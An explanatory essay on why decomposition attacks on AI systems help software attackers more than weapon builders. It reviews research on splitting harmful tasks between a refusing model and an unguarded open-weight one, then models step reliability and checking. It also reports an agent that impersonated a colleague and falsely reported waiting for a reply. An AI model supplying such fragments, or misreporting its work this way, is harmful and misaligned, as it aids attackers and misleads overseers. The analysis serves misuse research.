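# Why recombining fragments is easier for software than for physical weapons

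## What it means to split a harmful task and reassemble the answers

Correct answers from an AI system are more useful to an attacker who works in software than to one who works in chemistry or biology. A programmer can join pieces of code and run the result on the same computer in an afternoon, and can usually see at once whether it works. Answers about chemistry or biology are only instructions that somebody has to carry out with real materials, and a mistake in an early step may not show until the end of the work, if it shows at all.

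In a decomposition attack, someone gets a harmful project done by asking AI systems for its parts separately. Each answer is a fragment, a component that looks harmless alone but that the attacker intends to use in a harmful whole. Recombination means assembling the fragments into something that works. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but in a decomposition attack no single request has to look harmful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that resisting hostile prompts is not enough to make a model safe, since the same question can serve an innocent or a harmful purpose. To catch the pattern, a developer has to look across many requests, which is harder than judging one.

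### A model that refuses and a model that does not

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, provides the threat model, a description of the attacker and the means available. The attacker can use a very capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model without effective safeguards. Many harmful projects mix parts that are hard but harmless with parts that are harmful but easy. The attacker gives the hard, harmless parts to the capable model, which never produces a harmful output, and the rest to the weaker model.

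In the paper's first experiment, the goal was to write code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded 43% of the time when combined with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards). Neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. On a set of hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the best single model. These numbers are out of date, since people can now download models far better than either Claude 3 Opus or Llama 2 70B.

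These results also have limits that matter for any comparison between fields. Every task was digital: code, images, scripts and tweets. The paper mentions bioterrorism as something developers test for, but none of its experiments involved a physical weapon. Jones and colleagues didn't run the code. They had another model, GPT-4, judge whether each program would work, so 43% is the share of programs that GPT-4 judged to be working. Some of the authors found it hard to judge the code without help from an AI model, but they had no trouble judging the images by looking at each one.

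### What the guarded model adds

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available, though organisations define the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used the term for the improvement from one model version to the next.

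For decomposition attacks there is a sharper definition, because the attacker's other means is the weaker model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it as a difference between two rates on the same set of tasks:

uplift = success rate with the guarded model's help − success rate of the weaker model alone

If the weaker model can already do a task, the two rates are close and the guarded model has contributed little, however many harmless-looking questions it answered. Splitting matters only where the guarded model is better, so a test of decomposition attacks needs tasks that the weaker model fails. Brown and colleagues built such a test from difficult multiple-choice questions, keeping about 1% of those they generated. When they put the biology questions to GPT-5 directly, it answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused most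 of them. Splitting the questions raised the rate to between 45% and 51%, depending on the variant of the attack. The uplift is somewhat smaller than those rates because the weaker model alone did about as well as random guessing, which gets some multiple-choice questions right.

The same subtraction applies to the older results. Llama 2 70B succeeded on about 3% of the code tasks alone and 43% with help from Claude 3 Opus, an uplift of about 40 percentage points. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, succeeded on 25% alone and 31% with the same help, so the guarded model added 6 points for an attacker who already had Mixtral.

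At the end of 2026, guarded models lead open-weight models by only months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index of ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level of the best publicly available closed model 93 days earlier. The lag appears longer in computer security. The research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for models released up to June, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

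Little prevents people from using these open-weight models for harm. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse, and the developer cannot take the weights back once they are public. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the leading closed models in security and biology, refused none of the offensive-security or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

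A short lag means that attackers need a guarded model for fewer tasks, and that each of those tasks stops requiring one within months. But the weaker model in a decomposition attack is also much stronger than it was in 2024, and Jones and colleagues found that success tended to rise with the quality of both models. A lag of a few months can also still mean a large difference in ability. AISI counts two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing.

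### From correct answers to a working whole

An attacker who has correct fragments still needs a way to join them and a way to know that the result works. Discussions of misuse often treat these needs as one, and most measurements cover only the fragments. For example, Brown and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. A correct answer shows that the attacker obtained a piece of knowledge, but not whether the attacker could use it with everything else the project requires.

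The code experiment gives some idea of how much the joining matters. In every pairing, Claude 3 Opus supplied the hard part of the same programming tasks, and a weaker model had to finish the job. The success rate was 4% with Llama 2 13B, 43% with Llama 2 70B and 50% with Mistral 7B. Good fragments were plainly not enough for Llama 2 13B, but the weaker models differed in willingness as well as skill, so joining doesn't explain all of the variation.

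The need to know whether the result works is easy to overlook in this literature because the formal threat model assumes the attacker can always check. Jones and colleagues write r for a test that gives 1 if an output is what the attacker wants and 0 if it is not. The attacker knows r, applies it to each output, and tries again after every 0 until the attempts run out. The model therefore assumes a perfect test that takes no resources to apply. This is a reasonable idealisation for much software, since running the program comes close to applying r. In a biological or chemical project, the attacker may not have the resources to apply any such test more than once or twice, and may not be able to tell a 0 from a 1.

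People who study biological misuse have begun to separate these needs. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that most studies had examined whether AI helps people describe a plan, and that there is a large gap between describing a design and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that evaluations measure five things separately: getting information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Of these, only getting information is clearly a matter of having correct fragments. Troubleshooting and recovery both depend on noticing that something has gone wrong.

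### A spreadsheet formula and a loaf of bread

How hard the joining and the checking are depends on the field, and two everyday products show the range.

Composability is how readily separately made parts work together without changes. For example, a spreadsheet formula for a salesperson's commission reads the sales total from one cell, puts the commission in another, and changes nothing else on the sheet. Any other formula can then use that number, no matter who wrote it or when. The ingredients of a loaf, by contrast, act on each other. King Arthur Flour's *Why didn't my bread rise?* (2014) explains that sugar absorbs water, so a dough with a lot of sugar leaves too little for the yeast and rises slowly or stops rising. Whole-wheat flour in a recipe for white flour makes a lower loaf, even though nothing is wrong with the flour or the recipe, so the company recommends finding a recipe written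 for whole wheat.

Software parts can also fail to fit together, in ways that do not show where they connect. Davis (2006), in *Composability*, an appendix to a US National Research Council report on military simulation, calls parts composable only if people can readily assemble them in different ways for different purposes. Two programs that work together in only one arrangement, perhaps after an awkward one-off fix, do not meet this definition. According to Davis, one program must also be able to read the other's output, the output must have the same meaning in both programs, and their assumptions must be compatible and true. His example is "the temperature", which might be that of the sea surface, an average along a path through the water, or that of the air over a battlefield. A program will accept any of these numbers without an error. High composability therefore saves the attacker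 the work of reshaping the parts, but somebody still has to find out whether the whole is right.

How easily fragments can be recombined is a question of checkability, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can tell whether a part or the whole works. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses a sales commission formula to show how a fault is found. The company pays 5% on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% on anything less, but the formula uses "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". If the user enters exactly $1,500, the sheet returns $45 instead of $75. The test takes seconds, costs nothing and can be repeated with other amounts, and a wrong result lets the user trace the fault to the formula.

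Bread is slower to test, and its failures are harder to diagnose. King Arthur Flour baked two loaves that differed only in two tablespoons of water, about 12% of the liquid, and the drier one struggled to rise. The full effect appears only in the finished loaf, and a low loaf can have several causes. The dough may have been too dry or too sweet, the top may have dried out while it was rising, or the pan may have been half an inch too wide, so that the dough expanded sideways instead of upward. A baker can make an intermediate check, a test of one step before the next builds on it, by watching the dough in the mixer, where it barely touches the side of the bowl if the moisture is right. Judging this takes practice and relies on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people find hard to write down. A beginner with the same recipe may look at the same dough and see nothing wrong.

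A silent failure is a fault that gives no sign when it occurs and shows only later, if at all. The dry dough is a silent failure for the beginner, and so is the commission formula, which gives the right answer for every sales total except $1,500 and could stay in use for years. Such faults are common. Poon and colleagues cite a finding that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contained errors of some kind. Chemical engineers call such a fault an *unrevealed failure*, a term in the safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers for failures that may lie dormant until thorough diagnostic testing finds them.

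Software, like physical work, can fail silently. *FailureAtlas* (2026) catalogues faults in the systems that serve AI models and divides these faults into loud ones, which set off alarms and get repaired, and silent ones, which pass every standard health check and so persist. AI systems that write code run into silent failures too. In one run that *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes, a coding agent tried at step 2 to enter a project folder. The command failed without any message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place until an error appeared at step 23.

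Mistakes are easier to find and correct in software than in physical work. The agent's run left a record of every command, so the researchers could trace the fault back to step 2, and repeating the work from there takes some computing time. The baker with the low loaf has no such record and can test a guess about the water only by baking another loaf.

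## How checks between steps change the chance of success

A baker who can test a recipe only by baking a whole loaf will need more attempts than one who can check the dough at each stage. Simple probability shows how many more, and the same calculation applies to an attacker who has to carry out a set of collected fragments in order.

Suppose a project has n steps, each step goes right with probability p, and a fault in one step doesn't make a fault in another more or less likely. The whole works only if every step goes right:

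chance that the whole works = pⁿ

Someone who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will succeed on only 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of attempts. Small gains in reliability let a person complete more steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to find the number of steps at which success falls to a given level. The chance of finishing falls to one half after about three steps at 80% reliability per step, and after 69 steps at 99%.

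### How much work a check saves

The amount of work depends on E, the average number of tries needed to get one success. *Number of Trials to First Success*, on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, derives E from p, the chance that a try succeeds. The first try always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the person where they started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

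If the person has only an end-to-end test, each try is a full run of n steps, and it works with probability pⁿ. The person needs 1/pⁿ runs on average:

step-executions with an end-to-end test only = n/pⁿ

A step-execution is one performance of one step. With a perfect check after every step, the person repeats only the step that failed, and each step takes 1/p tries on average:

step-executions with a perfect check after each step = n/p

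If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, finishing all ten takes an average of about 93 step-executions when the person can test only the final result, and 12.5 when they can test and redo each step. If they can also test the work after step 5 and keep it, but have no other intermediate check, each half takes about 15 step-executions and the total falls from 93 to about 31.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to a language model. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. They calculated that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves between corrections, so they corrected errors at every move. For each move, the system sampled the model repeatedly and accepted an answer only when it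 was three votes ahead of any other. It finished without an error. Without correction, a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would usually fail within the first few hundred. The puzzle is an easy case because the researchers supplied the strategy and each move had one right answer.

The value of a check also depends on how long a run takes. The person with ten steps and only an end-to-end test needs 9.3 runs on average, which take about nine minutes at one minute per run and about a year at six weeks per run. Perfect checks that take no extra time reduce these totals to 75 seconds and seven and a half weeks. A programmer can therefore do without intermediate checks far more easily than someone whose runs take weeks. Without intermediate checks, about one person in ten will still have no success after 20 runs, which take 20 minutes in the fast case and more than two years in the slow one.

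### Simon's two watchmakers

The n/p formula applies when the person keeps the finished steps after a later one fails. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed how much this matters with a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so he loses only the assembly he is working on when he answers a call. Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption at each part and estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch.

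An exact calculation gives about half that ratio. Tempus has to place n parts in a row without interruption, and each placement succeeds with probability q. A proof in *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) implies that the average number of failures before such a run is (1 − qⁿ)/qⁿ. Since a share 1 − q of all placements fail, dividing by 1 − q gives the average number of placements:

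placements needed = (1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q)qⁿ)

With n = 1,000 and q = 0.99, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements. Hora needs about 1,170, because he completes 111 assemblies of ten parts at an average of 10.6 placements each. Tempus therefore needs about 1,970 times as many. Simon's estimate is higher because he counted five placements for each of Hora's attempts. Hora loses about five placements when he is interrupted, but he finishes nine out of ten attempts, and those take ten placements each. The correction doesn't affect Simon's conclusion, and he warned readers not to take the number seriously.

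Tempus knows at once when a watch has fallen apart, but he has no way to keep his work. For the project with ten steps at 80%, the watchmaker formula shows that noticing a fault immediately cuts the work from 93 step-executions to 42. Also keeping the earlier steps cuts it to 12.5. Keeping the work matters much more in a long chain. Tempus would need about 23 million placements if he discovered interruptions only at the end, 2.3 million if he noticed them at once, and about 1,010 if he also kept every part already in place. A programmer can save a copy after each step, but an attacker whose failed step ruins the material has to start again, as Tempus does, even with a perfect check.

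### One weak step

In practice, steps differ in difficulty. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The name refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and was destroyed when one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned. A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

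The product of the steps' success rates can never exceed the lowest rate. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds only 20% of the time, the whole process works about 18% of the time, and perfecting the other nine raises that only to 20%.

Because the chances of getting each step right multiply, help with one step also adds more to the overall chance of success for people who are already good at the rest. Suppose advice from an AI system raises the chance of getting one step of ten right from 50% to 90%. For an expert who gets each of the other nine right 90% of the time, the overall chance of success rises from 19% to 35%. For a novice who gets each of them right 50% of the time, it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

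Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant can't substitute two mediocre chefs for a good one. A quick, easy check weakens that assumption, because a person can attempt the weak step many times and keep the attempt that passes. In the example where one step has a 20% chance of success, completing the whole process takes an average of 14 step attempts with perfect checks between steps and 55 with only an end-to-end test.

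The position of the weak step also matters. Kremer describes a workshop in which one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the earlier work was acceptable. A late mistake in such a process wastes more work, so in Kremer's model the most skilled workers do the last stages. If faults are noticed at once but ruin the item, finishing one item takes an average of 15 steps, counting repeats, when the 20% step comes first and 52 when it comes last.

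### Checks that pass faulty work

Most checks miss some faults. The false-pass rate f is the share of faulty parts that a check wrongly accepts. Suppose for now that good parts always pass. Of all the parts a person makes, a share p are good and pass, while a share (1 − p)f are faulty and pass anyway, so:

chance that a part that passed is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Aksu (2026) proves a more general version, stated in odds, in *Odds Law*. When good parts always pass, passing a check multiplies the odds that a part is right by 1/f. At p = 0.8 the odds start at 4 to 1, and passing a check with f = 0.05 raises them to 80 to 1. The table applies such checks to all ten steps.

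| False-pass rate f | Chance that a step that passed is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average step-executions per working whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.88 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.31 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 93 |

Even a check that misses half of all faults cuts the work by more than half. But the last column assumes the person can also test the finished whole and start again if it fails. Without that final test, someone whose checks have a false-pass rate of 0.05 has a 12% chance of a faulty result after all ten steps pass, and cannot tell whether they have one.

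A part that passes its check is less likely to be right when the step is difficult. At f = 0.05, 83% of passing parts are right when p = 0.2, compared with 98.8% when p = 0.8. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports a similar pattern in programming. Among programs that had passed a basic set of tests, those from weaker models failed a fuller set more often than those from stronger models, and further retries against the basic tests could not remove this error. When the analysis included a penalty for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

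Repeating the same check helps less than adding independent ones, because the faults it misses once are the ones it is most likely to miss again. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) considers a case where half the answers are right at the start and each check catches 70% of the faults. If the checks were independent, about six in a million of the answers that passed ten checks would be wrong. With a moderate correlation between the checks, 18 in a thousand would be wrong. If the checker can never detect certain faults, repeating the check cannot raise accuracy above a fixed ceiling, and Han recommends using a different kind of check or source of evidence instead.

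AI systems that check their own work have large blind spots of this kind. Han cites a finding by Tsui that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. With a false-pass rate of 64.5%, the chance that all ten steps in the ten-step example are right would be 22%, about twice the chance with no checks.

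Checks can also reject good work, and a person may then spoil it by trying to fix it, as a beginner does by adding water to dough that was fine. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) states that a check helps only if it leads to more repairs of faulty steps than damage to good ones. If steps go right 80% of the time, a check that leads to the repair of half the faulty ones raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, to 90%. But if the check also raises a false alarm on a quarter of the good steps, and the person spoils half of those, the rate falls back to 80%.

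### Finding the fault after a failed run

If someone can inspect the work after each step, they can find a fault by first checking the midpoint. If the work is right there, the fault came later. Otherwise it came earlier. Each check halves the number of steps left to search, so finding one fault among n steps takes about log₂(n) inspections, or at most four for ten steps and ten for a thousand. This works only if the work stays visibly wrong after the fault. If there are several faults, it finds the earliest.

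Without intermediate states to inspect, a person learns from a failed run only that something went wrong, which was already likely. In the ten-step example, learning that the run failed raises the chance that any given step was faulty only from 20% to 22%. About 70% of failed runs contain more than one fault, so correcting one is often not enough. As with the loaf, testing a guess about the cause takes another full run, which can fail because of a new mistake in another step.

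Having records doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before its effect appeared was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

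In one run from the study, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anthropic's Claude did the annotation for the study. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents notice a fault and recover.

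### When faults are not independent

The formula pⁿ assumes that the chance of a fault is constant and that faults are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions by giving models a list of numbers to look up and add to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models made more mistakes when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

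Later studies of AI agents also give the formula mixed support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the success rate falls geometrically as steps are added, as pⁿ predicts, but also that the risk of failure rises during a run, which would not happen if p were constant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption but concludes that real runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. The formula is therefore better for comparing fields than for forecasting the result of a single project.

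Aksu gives limits on the chance of success that hold even if the steps aren't independent. The whole process can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, and its chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' chances of failure. For ten steps at 99%, the chance of success must lie between 90% and 99%, so independence hardly matters. For ten steps at 80%, it can lie anywhere between 0% and 80%. It would be 80% if four people in five got every step right and the fifth got every step wrong, in which case retrying would never help the fifth person.

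Repeating the work also fails when the fault is in the instructions. A wrong answer from an AI system will spoil every run until somebody replaces it, whereas a person who misreads a scale may read it correctly next time. The average of 9.3 runs applies only to mistakes that don't recur. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have repeated after going back to an earlier saved state.

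### Parts that clash and tests that destroy

Checking each part separately cannot reveal a fault that arises only when the parts are combined. Simon noted that even someone who knows the parts of a complex system and the laws of their interaction may struggle to infer how the whole will behave. Aksu's model of recombination multiplies the probability that all the parts are correct by the probability that correct parts combine correctly. If the second probability is one half, perfect checks on all ten steps still leave a 50% chance of failure.

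Composability affects how many such clashes are possible. Ten parts in a line, each affecting only the next, have nine pairs that can clash. If every part can affect every other, there are 45. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of clashing, the chance of avoiding any clash is 91% for the line and 64% when all the parts interact.

Some tests also use up what they test. Striking a match shows that it worked, but the match can't be used again. If the material is uniform, as in a well-mixed liquid, a small sample can stand for the rest. But if each item comes from a separate attempt that succeeds 80% of the time, a successful test of one item doesn't change the next one's 80% chance of working, and the tested item has to be replaced. Software avoids this problem because a programmer can run one copy of a program and keep an identical one.

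## Why pieces of software can be joined and tested cheaply

Suppose someone has 5,000 holiday photographs and wants a program that renames them and sorts them by year. An AI system supplies the program in three parts. The date reader finds the day each picture was taken. The renamer puts that date at the front of the file's name. The sorter moves the file into a folder named after the first four characters of the new name, so a picture from 2024 should end up in a folder called 2024.

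Before running the program on all 5,000 pictures, the user copies three into a spare folder and tests it there. The program puts a picture from July 3, 2024 in a folder called "03-0". Those are the first four characters of 03-07-2024, so the date reader is probably putting the day first. The user runs the date reader alone to confirm this, changes one line, deletes the spare folder, copies the three pictures again and reruns the program. The repair takes about a minute and puts none of the originals at risk.

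### Parts that hide their workings

The renamer needs a date in an agreed format, regardless of how the date reader found it. Programmers call such an agreement an interface. It specifies what a part takes in and what it gives back, but not what happens in between.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) makes the classic argument for small interfaces. It compares two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and sorts all the rotations alphabetically. In the conventional design, each part carried out one processing step and worked directly on shared tables in memory. In the alternative, which Parnas called information hiding, each part hid one design decision from the others. For example, only one part contained the details of how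 the computer stored the lines, and the other parts used it to get characters by position.

Parnas then considered changes a programmer might later want to make. Storing the lines in a new way meant changing every part of the conventional design, but only one part of the information-hiding design. Programmers using the conventional design also had to work out the table formats together in advance, while those using information hiding had to agree on little more than the names of some functions and the number and type of their inputs. This helps anyone who collects parts from sources that don't communicate, such as separate conversations with an AI system.

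Code isn't automatically easy to join and test in pieces. Parnas expected most programmers to choose the conventional design, and he noted that the systems notorious for problems in his day were often highly modular.

### When working parts clash

An interface can also leave out something that matters. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe building a software design tool called Aesop from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, and two systems for passing messages between programs. They had the source code, the packages were all in C or C++, and other projects had used each one successfully. They expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. At first, saving a simple diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes.

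Each package had seemed to work in initial tests, but problems arose from its designers' assumptions about the rest of the system. Three of the packages had their own loops for waiting for events such as an incoming message, and the loops were incompatible. The team had to take one apart and rewrite it so that it also checked for another package's events. The designers of the database had assumed that the tools using it would be independent of each other, so its locks interfered with tools that were supposed to cooperate. The team wrote its own replacement for that function. Garlan and colleagues say that nobody foresaw the clashes because developers never document such assumptions.

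Joining software had become much easier by 2009, when Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom published a follow-up paper, also titled *Architectural Mismatch*. Developers were reusing thousands of lines of other people's code for every line they wrote. Much of this code came in libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that a program can call. Open-source communities had settled on common frameworks and build procedures, and often offered several packages for the same job, so a developer could pick one that fitted. Virtual machines, which present the same standard environment on different computers, removed some of the differences between platforms. A programmer can now make an exact copy of a library and the environment in which it worked, which isn't possible with physical materials and a workshop.

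The clashes didn't disappear. Virtual machines behaved differently on different platforms, and connecting an old program to a newer system often meant rewriting almost all of it. But Garlan and colleagues also observe that a mismatch is relatively easy to see once the system is running, even if its cause and cure are not. For the most part, then, a clash between software parts means extra work for programmers.

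Both articles predate AI systems that write code. Much of the extra work on Aesop went into translating between packages and rebuilding functions. An AI agent can now attempt such work, run the result, read any errors and try again. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, describes rapid progress by agents that generate and verify repeatedly until the result is satisfactory.

### Running the program as a test

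The photographer could test the program at no cost because it runs on the same computer that holds its code. When a program stops with an error, the message usually gives the file and the line where it stopped. The fault may lie elsewhere, but the programmer knows where to start looking. A 1970 textbook that Parnas quotes listed this among the benefits of modules, since programmers can test each one independently and trace an error to a particular module, which limits how much they have to search.

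Programmers also write tests that are small programs, and a computer can rerun hundreds of these after every change. Developers use such tests in SWE-bench, a set of real faults from open-source projects, to measure AI coding ability. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each task comes with two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and passes once somebody has fixed the fault, so it checks the new code itself. The second group passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, so it checks whether adding the new code has broken anything elsewhere.

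A failed attempt to join pieces of software usually does little lasting damage, because programmers routinely save each version of their code and can return to any of them. They can also delete a test environment and create it again. But a program can still do things that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a photograph.

Attempts can also run at the same time. If each of ten independent attempts has a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one works, and with enough computers, running all ten takes no longer than running one. The user still needs a test to identify the working version.

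### When the tests are wrong

Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct code, so in 2024 OpenAI had experts select 500 of the tasks, under the name SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed every candidate task, but many faulty tests still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 82 (59.4%), or about one in six of the full 500 even if the rest are sound.

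In 49 of the tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which wasn't in the task description, so a program that fixed the fault without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

These flaws matter more for measuring models than for using them. Someone whose photographs end up in the right folders won't reject the program because a function has an unexpected name, so in this respect the scores understate what a user could get from a model. But exposure to the tasks in training inflates the scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, which they had evidently seen in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

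Tests that are too lenient are a greater risk to a user. In the resampling study by Stroebl and colleagues, for example, faulty programs passed the basic tests.

### Verifier's law

Easy testing also affects the quality of the fragments themselves. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easily the results can be verified. This is because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts, an automatic process scores them, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers can't use this method at scale without an easy way to score attempts.

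Wei gives five conditions that make a task suitable. Code meets most of them, though how well depends on the program and its tests.

| Condition | How far code meets it |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes for whether a photograph is in the right folder, no for whether the code is elegant |
| A check takes seconds | Yes for most small programs, no for a fault that appears only after weeks of use |
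| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes, on as many computers as the developer can pay for |
| The result of the check closely tracks quality | Only as far as the tests are good, and SWE-bench Verified shows how hard good tests are to write |
| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | One test gives only a pass or a fail, but the share of tests passed, or the running time, gives a scale |

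Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that an AI system can practise a task if it can start afresh after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. With software, a model can ruin a project thousands of times during training and still start each new attempt with an intact copy.

Easy testing helps software attackers in two ways. They can test what a model supplies, and the model probably supplies better work because its developers could test so many of its attempts in training. Wei argues that progress is much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster. Developers can mark written answers about biology against a key as easily as they can run code, so a model may become very good at such questions. But to find out whether a procedure works, they need a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical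 materials, and each attempt takes far longer.

The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so this record contains few of the hard-to-verify tasks that are also needed to test the law. The essay *Benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that this selection leads people to overestimate how well models handle long projects. It adds, only as anecdotal support, that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

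Progress on such tasks may also seem slow partly because of how people measure it. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models released over three years attempted the same piece of research. The ability seemed to emerge suddenly, but a finer scale showed steady improvement that had been visible years earlier. Nobody has shown that ease of training is proportional to ease of checking, so it is safer to read the law as a tendency that favours software for now.

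### Expensive checks and ambiguous checks

*Benchmarking real work* separates hard-to-verify tasks whose goal is unclear from those whose goal is clear but where it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. Wei's diet example is of the second kind, because anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether this is good for people in general. The goal of a strategy memo is unclear, because two competent readers can disagree about the memo's quality and no experiment will settle the matter. Yang similarly divides checks into those that take few resources, those that take many, and those that are subjective. He puts code in the first group because a language model can write many of the tests and a computer can run them almost automatically.

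Someone with enough money, equipment or patience can carry out a demanding test. But if the goal is unclear, nobody can judge the result until somebody decides what they want, as the photographer did by asking for one folder per year instead of a tidy collection. An attacker usually has a clear goal, at least for the project as a whole, so the main difference between software and physical weapons is how much money, equipment and time it takes to find out whether they work.

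People can also do much of the work of checking in advance. Wei notes that checking code by reading it is tedious, but that once somebody has written tests with good coverage, checking any further solution is quick. This works less well if one model writes both the program and its tests, because a model that has misread the request can make the same mistake in both, and the program will then pass. More tests from the same source add little in that case, as with the correlated checks that Han analysed.

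### What a finite set of tests can't establish

Suppose the photographer's repair had put the year first but left the day before the month, so that July 3, 2024 became 2024-03-07. The sorter uses only the year, so every picture would still go into the right folder. Nobody would notice until they looked for July's pictures and found some under March.

A test that rejects impossible dates would catch this fault on 221 of the 365 days in an ordinary year, because the month number would be above 12. On another 132 days the fault would produce a valid but wrong date, and on the remaining 12, such as May 5, the date would come out right. If the pictures are spread evenly over the year, a test on ten random pictures would miss the fault about once in 11,000 tries.

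Random testing works so well here because the fault appears on most inputs. A security hole may appear on only one input among trillions, and the person looking for it chooses inputs deliberately. A box that accepts 20 characters from an ordinary keyboard has more than 10³⁹ possible entries, so even a billion tests would cover almost none of them. A program can therefore pass all its author's tests and still be insecure. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify it, but only against an exact definition of "secure". If that definition leaves out the route an intruder takes, the proof doesn't protect against it.

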